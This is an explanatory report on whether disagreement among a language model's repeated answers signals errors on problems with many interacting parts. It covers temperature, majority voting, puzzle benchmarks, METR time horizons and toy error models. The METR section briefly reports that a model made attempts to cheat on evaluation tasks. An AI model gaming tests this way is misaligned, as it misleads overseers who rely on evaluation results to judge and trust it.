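# Disagreement among a language model's answers as a warning on problems with many interacting parts

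## What does it mean for a model's answers to disagree on a problem with many interacting parts?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance. Asking the same model the same question twice may therefore produce two different answers. Answers to an easy question usually differ only in wording, but answers to a hard one may reach different results, and ten runs may produce ten different results.

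Researchers trust a model's answer more when most runs on the same problem agree and less when they differ. This practice took hold with school arithmetic, where it works fairly well. It is less clear what disagreement means for a timetable or a large computer program, where the right choice for one part depends on several others and a single mistake can change the final result.

### Why repeated runs differ

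The small pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Values below one concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens and values above one spread it out, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. In the standard formula, which *DoubtLess* (2026) sets out, a token $v$ with score $z_v$ has, at temperature $T$, the probability

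$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first token then has a probability of about 67% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Most systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. A vocabulary contains many tokens that are individually improbable but occasionally come up, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that they can make the text degenerate. The developers of Qwen3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, recommend a temperature of 0.6 and drawing from at most the 20 most likely tokens.

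A language model computes the probabilities for each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn. One different token near the start can therefore change the whole solution. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier findings that repeated runs vary most in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model give the same answer every time, but in practice some variation remains. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The responses were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York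 City". He traced the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum slightly. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which no single user can see or control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

This leftover variation is small compared with the variation that sampling produces. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that the small model GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero, while almost every run at 0.7 produced a new text. Users of many recent models cannot choose the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not allow it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and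 Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting it can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

A lower temperature would not reliably prevent errors either. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model can start with either a guess or a plan. The model is more likely to start with the guess, but this leads to the correct answer only 55% of the time, while planning and then calculating does so 95% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model guess almost always, so its runs start more alike but reach the correct answer less often.

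### From single runs to a distribution over answers

Two runs may differ in every sentence of their working and still reach the same result, so what matters for reliability is the spread of final answers. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the working and $a$ for the final answer. The probability that the model ends at answer $a$ is then

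$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is a sum over every piece of working it might write. Each term is the probability of that working multiplied by the probability that the model then answers $a$. An answer can have a high probability even if no single piece of working that leads to it is likely, provided that many pieces of working lead to it.

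Nobody can compute the sum for a hard question, because there are far too many possible workings. But each run is a draw from the distribution, so the shares of the different answers among, say, forty runs estimate that distribution, much as a poll estimates an election result. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) likewise treats a single run as one realisation of a random process.

The poll requires independent samples, meaning answers from the same model to the same question in separate runs, where no run has access to another's output. These samples still share whatever biases training left in the model, just as ten independent tosses of a bent coin are all affected by the bend.

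Measuring disagreement requires deciding which answers are the same. "One half" and "0.5" are the same answer, and the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace do not contradict each other. This is easy to decide for numbers but hard for computer programs and proofs. Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that counting exact matches splits the support for one solution among its many written forms. Some apparent disagreement is therefore only a difference in how the same answer is written.

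### Separate parts, long chains and interacting parts

A problem can have many parts that don't interact. On a sheet of twenty unrelated sums, for example, a pupil who gets the seventh wrong can still get the other nineteen right, and anyone can check or redo the seventh without looking at the rest.

A long chain of steps is easier to get wrong because an error in one step carries into the next. Starting with 7, doubling it, subtracting 3, and multiplying by 4 gives 44. If the subtraction gives 12 instead of 11, the final result is 48, even though the multiplication is correct. But errors only carry forward, so a checker who verifies each step in order will find the first bad one.

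Suppose a school has chemistry at nine, biology at ten and maths at eleven. No two of these classes can share an hour, because chemistry and biology need the same laboratory, biology and maths have the same teacher, and chemistry and maths have the same pupils. The biology pupils also have sport at nine. If the school has to move chemistry to ten, biology must go to eleven because of the sport, and maths must then go to nine, so one change moves all three classes. A solver who forgets about the sport will swap chemistry and biology and leave maths at eleven, so an oversight about biology also puts maths at the wrong hour.

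This report is about problems like the timetable, in which the right treatment of one part depends on others, so an error in one part can make the final answer wrong. Checking the parts one at a time is not enough, because each may look reasonable by itself. Splitting the problem up is also risky, because it may remove the dependency that matters.

People often confuse the three kinds because all of them look long, and in all of them the chance of at least one slip grows with size. A language model also writes its solution to a timetabling problem from beginning to end, so the text resembles a chain even when the problem is not one. And a test that accepts only a perfect sheet of twenty sums makes separate parts look as fragile as interacting ones, although that fragility comes from the marking scheme.

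### Three sets of ten answers

Suppose a school asks a model for the smallest number of weekly hours needed to fit all its classes. There is one correct number. Three invented sets of ten runs show what a user might see.

| Ten answers | Most frequent answer | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 16 | 14 | 90% |
| 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 16, 16, 16, 16, 15 | 14 | 50% |
| 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 21 | none | 10% |

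The plurality answer is the most frequent answer, whether or not more than half of the runs give it. Agreement is the share of runs that give the plurality answer. Dispersion is how widely the runs spread over different answers. There are several formulas for dispersion, but in these sets it is easy to see without one.

Nine matching answers out of ten suggest that the model leans strongly towards 14 and that different workings lead to it. Some of the agreement may be luck, because an answer that the model gives 70% of the time will still appear nine or more times in about 15% of sets of ten. The larger doubt is whether 14 is right. If the model tends to overlook the same rule each time, the nine runs will repeat the same mistake and produce a wrong consensus, meaning high agreement on an incorrect answer.

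The five-to-four split, by contrast, suggests that a particular point divides the runs, perhaps a rule that five of them applied and four did not. The one-vote lead means very little, because another ten runs could easily reverse it. But the split does give a reviewer something specific to look for, the point where the two groups diverge.

When ten runs give ten different answers, we can't tell from the answers where in the problem the runs went wrong. Only one number can be correct, so at least nine of the runs are wrong, and nothing in the set shows which answer is right, if any is. The model probably has no reliable way of solving this problem, though it may handle many of the parts well.

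### Majority voting

The habit of treating agreement as evidence goes back largely to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The team, at Google Research, showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its steps, sampled many solutions to each question, and returned the most frequent final answer. They called this self-consistency. It is also known as majority voting, although the most frequent answer need not have a majority.

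In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues built their method on the hypothesis that correct solutions, however varied, should agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do, because mistakes are less likely to lead to the same answer.

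Taking the most common answer from forty samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the raw probability that the model had assigned to the solution gave an accuracy of only 59.9%. Adjusting the probabilities for the length of the solution gave 74.1%, almost the same as a plain count, because the adjusted probabilities were similar for all the solutions. The count of repeated answers therefore held information that the model's probability for any single solution did not. Voting doesn't help when the correct answer almost never appears, so the smaller model UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting on a task of joining the last letters of four words.

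Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the share of runs that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They proposed using low consistency as a sign of low confidence, and wrote that their method gives a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

Grade-school arithmetic is limited evidence for that hypothesis. Henry's trip takes two steps, and the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's. The hypothesis might hold even better for a timetable, because there are many different dependencies to overlook and each oversight could lead to a different wrong answer. But one oversight might also be so tempting that most runs make it, in which case the wrong answer would win the vote.

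### Whether dispersion is fail-safe

If a model's answers always disagreed when it made errors, a user would know when to stop relying on it. Engineers call systems that behave this way fail-safe. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure", and adds that the safe conditions should be defined for each application. The American railway rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, describe a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. The old railway semaphore is the classic example. If the cable that holds the signal arm breaks, gravity brings the arm to "danger" and the trains stop, even if nobody has noticed the break.

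Using dispersion among a model's answers as a warning is similar to the practice, common in aircraft, of computing the same quantity on three machines and treating a mismatch as the sign of a fault. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* broadly enough to allow for this, since its definition covers failures that a system detects as well as those that simply occur. A known weakness of comparison is that three machines running the same faulty program will produce the same wrong number, leaving no mismatch to reveal the fault, and much the same is true of ten samples from one model.

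The system also has to respond to the mismatch once it appears. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes a system that just stops from one that moves into a safe mode and then stops. Majority voting by itself does neither. If a program must return the winner and gets ten different answers to the school's question, it will break the tie somehow and print a number, and the user won't know that the answers disagreed. To make the system safe, someone has to add a rule that it abstains when the answers vary widely, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person or a stronger system. Even abstaining is safe only if the school can wait for its timetable.

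Disagreement among a model's answers would be a fail-safe if errors on problems with many interacting parts reliably showed up as disagreement and if someone acted on it. The first condition is a factual claim about how language models go wrong, and the second is a matter of design.

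## How does a model's reliability change as a problem gains interacting parts?

Researchers test how models cope with growing problems by using puzzles whose size they can set. They keep the rules fixed, add a disk to the Tower of Hanoi or a passenger to a river-crossing puzzle, and record how often a model reaches a valid solution. Accuracy falls as the puzzles grow, but it is less clear how much of the fall comes from parts that depend on each other and how much from the solution getting longer.

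### Four puzzles from 2025

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind, though newer models have passed some of its limits. It tested models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In Blocks World, the solver turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another in the fewest moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

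The solutions lengthen at very different rates as the puzzles grow. Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks take 1,023. Checker Jumping with $n$ checkers of each colour takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$, so ten of each take only 120. The puzzles also differ in how much the moves interact. A Tower of Hanoi solution repeats one pattern, which makes it close to a long chain of steps. In River Crossing, every trip changes who is on each bank, and a trip that looks safe may leave no safe next trip.

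Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles of increasing size to compare reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. They analysed 25 samples per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models were more accurate on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but as they neared the size at which they failed, they began to write less, although most were well below their output limit. The team also put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

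The first wrong move came at irregular points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released in early 2025, made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and its solutions were valid only up to about the fourth move.

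So the length of a solution doesn't by itself predict failure. One possible reason is that moves interact more strongly in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another, that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and the models had seen few of them in training. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and small slips

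One quick reply to the paper, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that limits on output length cap the size of tower a model can solve. It assumes ten tokens per move. If a model has to write out the complete list of moves so far at every step, a solution of $M$ moves takes about $5M^2$ tokens. Six disks would then take about 20,000 tokens, and seven would take about 81,000, which exceeds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget of 64,000.

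But a model only needs to write the list once. That takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks, which fits in the budget, and about 2,600 for eight disks, where models began to fail. A shortage of space also can't explain a mistake before move 50. The objection does hold for towers of thirteen or more disks, because their lists don't fit in the budget.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found an error in the River Crossing test. A boat that holds $k$ people, where $k$ is three or less, can carry at most $2k - 1$ pairs across safely. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three people while adding pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and they counted the models' failures on these as failures of reasoning. The results for those puzzles therefore can't be used to judge reasoning. The result for three pairs is still valid because the boat held two people in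 that case, which is enough to carry three pairs across.

A third reply, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), accepts that accuracy collapses but disputes the cause. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, labelling the disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, but the curve matched the pattern expected if small random errors accumulated, without any breakdown in reasoning.

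The same curve fitted a task in which the choices do interact. The model had to pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. In the list 5, 6, 5, taking the 6 rules out both 5s, which together are worth more. The prompt contained detailed pseudocode for the method, but all the models still lost accuracy in the expected way as the list grew. On this account, a model that fails on a large puzzle may have the right method but make an error in carrying it out.

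The account doesn't fully explain Claude's twelve-disk failures. If slips came at a fixed rate per move, adding disks wouldn't make the first slip happen earlier. Perhaps the rate rises when the model has more disks to track, or perhaps the model approached the two tower sizes differently.

### Newer models on nine puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reran three of these puzzles with newer models and added six more: water jugs, Rubik's Cube, Sudoku, graph colouring, Boolean satisfiability, and cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, along with Qwen Plus, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Each puzzle had five or six difficulty levels. A program checked the answers and accepted only complete, valid solutions.

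The newer models got further on some of the old puzzles. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed stable at level 2 and above, where the other four models often failed. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. Across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Nearly half of Kimi K2's attempts produced no complete solution that the program could read. The average success rate fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4.

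Utsho and colleagues conclude that models' accuracy collapses at lower difficulty levels on tasks with many coupled constraints than on tasks with a repeating pattern, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Sudoku is the clearest example. Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1, and no model solved a higher level. In satisfiability, most models failed from level 3 on, although GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to level 6. The models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, for instance by repeating a digit in a Sudoku row or giving two connected points in a graph the same colour. Writing out longer working did not reliably improve their answers.

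This is the most direct evidence that coupling makes problems harder for models, but it has weaknesses. The difficulty levels were set by judgement, so level 3 of Sudoku and level 3 of the Tower of Hanoi may not be equally hard. If the Sudoku levels had increased in difficulty more gradually, the models' accuracy would have collapsed at a later level. Some results also don't fit the pattern. Graph colouring has many coupled constraints, but the models did well on its first three levels. The paper's discussion lists Rubik's Cube among the tasks where accuracy often collapses earliest, but its results show all six models solving the first three levels.

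The word "collapse" needs some care too. Utsho and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the difficulty and define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|$$

Almost any falling curve has a steepest point, so the formula will give a threshold even when accuracy declines gently. How sudden the decline looks also depends on the scale. Each extra disk doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so accuracy drops much more suddenly when plotted against the number of disks than against the number of moves.

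### Adding constraints without adding length

A cleaner experiment would keep the answer the same length and add only constraints. Boolean satisfiability makes this possible. The solver gets a set of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its conditions to hold. Take three clauses:

- $x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false
- $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is true
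- $x_1$ is false or $x_3$ is false

Setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to true and $x_2$ to false breaks the third clause. Changing $x_3$ to false fixes it but breaks the second. Changing $x_2$ to true as well satisfies all three. Fixing one clause can break another that was already satisfied, much as moving chemistry in the school timetable displaced biology and maths.

A formula with 100 variables has an answer of 100 values whether it has 200 clauses or 426, so extra clauses add constraints without lengthening the answer. Utsho and colleagues note that difficulty peaks at about 4.26 clauses per variable for randomly generated formulas with three conditions per clause. Large formulas of this kind almost always have many solutions well below that ratio and almost never have any well above it. In graph colouring, too, an extra connection between two points adds a constraint without lengthening the answer,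 because the number of points to colour stays the same.

If accuracy fell as the clause-to-variable ratio approached 4.26 while the number of variables stayed the same, interaction would be the likely cause. Longer working could still contribute, since a tightly constrained formula may need more of it to reach an answer of the same length. Utsho and colleagues name variables and clauses as separate controls but report their results on a single scale of levels, so a model's failure at level 3 could be due to more variables, more clauses or a ratio closer to 4.26.

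Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, counted constraints directly. They took 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and attached to each a few requirements from a list of ten. A model might have to check its units, define its symbols, or state the range in which an approximation holds. It complies with a set of requirements only if it gives written evidence for every one of them. Judges mark the final answer separately. The share of answers that met all the requirements fell quickly as their number rose:

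| Model | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.2% | 29.9% | 14.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 49.3% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5% | 18.7% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235b | 13.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Meanwhile the final answers stayed comparatively correct, and the strong models got more than 80% of them right.

The success rate inevitably falls somewhat as requirements are added, because missing one fails the whole set. If GPT-5.2 met each requirement independently and with equal probability, its 55.2% success rate on two requirements would mean it met each one about 74% of the time. It would then meet all three requirements 41% of the time, all four 30% and all five 23%, but its actual rates are far lower.

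Su and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure to coordinate several requirements in one piece of work. The longer lists may also contain harder requirements. GPT-5.2 met the requirement for a numerical method 82% of the time but stated the range of an approximation only 33% of the time. Few problems have five requirements, so the results for that group are noisy. GLM-4.7's score rose from 2.1% at four requirements to 5.9% at five.

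*SciIF* is a weaker test of interaction than it appears from its numbers, because its requirements mostly don't affect one another. Forgetting to write a one-line check of the units, for example, doesn't make the answer wrong. The paper does show that work can become less complete while the result stays right. Ten samples could agree on the correct number and all leave out the check that would have helped a reader judge whether to trust it.

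Nested sentences give a third kind of evidence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models with questions about sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed." Each level adds a clause inside the others, so a reader has to remember several nouns and match them to verbs that come in reverse order. For ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell steadily, with no sudden collapse, from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The marking may partly explain this difference from the puzzles, since each question about a sentence was marked separately, while one illegal move fails an entire puzzle.

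The sentences came in pairs with the same structure, one plausible and the other absurd, such as one about a waiter whom a mailman seated. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on both. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points at six. Both sentences in a pair had the same number of clauses, so that number can't explain the gap. As the structure got harder to follow, the models apparently relied more on what usually happens. The resulting errors could differ from random slips, because the same expectation can mislead a model on every run.

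### Solving sometimes and solving reliably

Most work lacks the exact rules of a puzzle. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures models on software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates both from a curve fitted to each model's results, which shows how the chance of success falls as human working time rises.

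METR's tasks are closer to problems with interacting parts than to sets of separate problems. METR includes only coherent tasks that can't be trivially split, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems. But the time a person needs for a task is only a rough measure of how much its parts interact. A task may take a day because its parts depend on each other or just because there is a lot to do.

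Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
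| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For these models, the 80% horizon is only a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. At the 50% level, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 could, but at 80% it was ahead by only four minutes. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Still, METR finds very similar trends at the two levels, which suggests that reliability is growing about as fast as capability and isn't catching up with it.

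A model can have a 50% success rate on a group of tasks without having an even chance on each one. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, running the model again would not have changed whether it succeeded. A model that fails a task ten times may also give ten different wrong results or the same one each time, and its success rate is the same in both cases.

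METR's figures for the newest models are much less certain. Metavert reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figures can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and it considers neither figure robust. The report gives no 80% figure, so the clearest comparison of the 50% and 80% horizons ends with models from the spring.

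Each new generation of models can handle harder problems before failing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs in 2025, and within about a year Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro could handle much harder versions. The 80% horizon of the best model in METR's data almost quadrupled between November 2025 and April 2026.

The limit has also moved for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way on 37 sets of tasks. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. It also did much better than GPT-5.5 on tasks that need several steps in a row, including all the puzzle tasks in the suite. A published threshold therefore describes the models tested and soon goes out of date.

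Models still fail when problems get large enough, at least when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on reasoning problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, each model solved 3 problems out of 100 at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. When the models could write, run and revise code, accuracy at large depth was 88%. Running code replaces the long exact computation in which a model's small errors accumulate. But the code won't include a rule that the model has overlooked, so a timetabling program that leaves out the biology pupils' sport will produce a wrong timetable even if it computes every step correctly.

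## Why do wrong answers scatter instead of settling on one?

If a language model makes mistakes in different parts of a problem on different runs, and each mistake leads to a different result, its answers will scatter even though it handles most of the problem well. A toy model shows how quickly this happens.

### Forty parts at 90% each

Suppose a problem has $n$ parts, and a language model independently gets each one right with probability 0.9. When it gets a part wrong, it always makes the same mistake on that part. If each combination of right and wrong parts gives a different final answer, there are $2^n$ possible answers, or 32 for five parts and about a trillion for forty.

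A run reaches the right answer only if it gets every part right, which has probability $0.9^n$. Two runs give the same answer if they handle each part the same way. On any one part, both are right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so they match on all $n$ parts with probability $0.82^n$. Twenty runs form 190 pairs that could match.

| Parts | Runs with the right answer | Chance that two runs match | Matching pairs expected in twenty runs |
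|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 70 |
| 10 | 35% | 14% | 26 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.9% | 3.6 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.07 |

When a problem has five parts, the right answer appears about twelve times in twenty runs, and each of the next most common answers appears once or twice. With forty parts, all twenty answers are different about 93% of the time, and none of them is right about 74% of the time.

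Yet the average run still gets 36 of the 40 parts right, and the right answer is still the most likely one. The next most likely are the 40 answers with exactly one mistake, each only a ninth as likely as the right answer. Twenty runs are too few to show this difference. In 500 runs, the right answer would appear about seven times on average and each one-mistake answer less than once, so the right answer would usually win the vote.

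A vote on whole answers uses only some of the information in the twenty runs. If the forty parts were unrelated sums, we could vote on each sum separately. About 18 of the twenty runs would be right on any given sum, and all forty winning answers would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. Voting part by part may fail on the school timetable, because hours taken from different runs may clash.

### Other ways to go wrong

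Most parts of a real problem can go wrong in more than one way. If each part has five equally likely mistakes, the right answer still appears in 1.5% of runs on forty parts, but two runs match about a third less often than in the original toy model. The right answer is also 45 times as likely as any single wrong answer. When two runs do match, they share the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 61% in the original model. This pattern is close to the hypothesis behind majority voting.

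Different mistakes can also lead to the same final answer. If a school asks only for the smallest number of weekly hours, forgetting a teacher and forgetting a laboratory may both give 15. On a multiple-choice question with four options, every mistake leads to one of three wrong answers.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same wrong answer. In the toy model with forty parts it is about 0.014%. For two Qwen3 models it was between 10% and 26% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and between 61% and 77% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. It was higher with reasoning switched on. The small number of options explains some of the GPQA figure, since random wrong choices among three options would match a third of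 the time. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random wrong guesses would match only about 0.1% of the time. Real mistakes are therefore much less varied than those in the toy model.

Runs may agree on a wrong answer partly because some mistakes are tempting. Suppose the language model gets one part wrong 70% of the time, always in the same way, and the other parts are as before. With five parts, the answer that contains only this mistake appears in 46% of runs and the right answer in 20%, so the wrong answer will usually win a vote. With forty parts, the shares fall to 1.1% and 0.5%, and twenty runs still almost always give twenty different answers. The answers scatter even though most runs make the same mistake, because the runs also make different mistakes in other parts. More runs would only make the wrong answer's lead clearer, and when two runs match, their shared answer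 would be right only about 10% of the time.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The toy model also assumes that every part has the same chance of success, whatever came before. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumption. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing a whole task falls to $s$ after

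$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Its chance reaches one half after about 7 steps if $p$ is 0.9, after 69 if $p$ is 0.99, and after 693 if $p$ is 0.999. A small gain in accuracy per step can thus greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can finish.

The chance of a slip may depend on how much the parts interact. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles like those in the Apple study. Their best model solved 97% of new Blocks World puzzles at the sizes it had trained on, but no model solved any River Crossing puzzle, even though those solutions averaged fewer than four moves and the Blocks World solutions about six. A model only has to check the top of a stack to tell whether a block can move, but it has to check everyone involved to tell whether a crossing is safe. These models had at most 124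 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not carry over to large models.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the chance that the total was still correct fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

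To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, although models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more errors, and larger models did not avoid this. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It may occur because training teaches a language model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

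Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers, and the record left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was nearly a fresh start.

Wrong reasoning seems harder to ignore than wrong totals. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy usually fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics, though the strongest models lost much less. On ten hard AIME problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. The researchers also used the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to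 make 24, because they could directly compare how two solutions were built. Models that had seen a wrong solution produced attempts that resembled it more closely than attempts made from scratch did. Accuracy still fell when the researchers told the models that the solution was wrong.

When samples are independent, an early mistake affects only the run it occurs in. Each run may build on a different mistake, so their wrong answers may differ. But if a model is repeatedly asked to revise one answer, the versions may agree simply because they copy the same mistake.

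When one error makes the next more likely, wrong answers may scatter more, depending on how strong the effect is. Suppose that in the forty-part toy model an error raises the chance of getting the next part wrong from 10% to 50%. The right answer still appears in 1.5% of runs, because the higher error rate applies only after an error. But the average number of mistakes rises from 4 to 6.6, and two runs match about a quarter less often. The wrong answers scatter more because each part that follows an error is as likely to be wrong as right.

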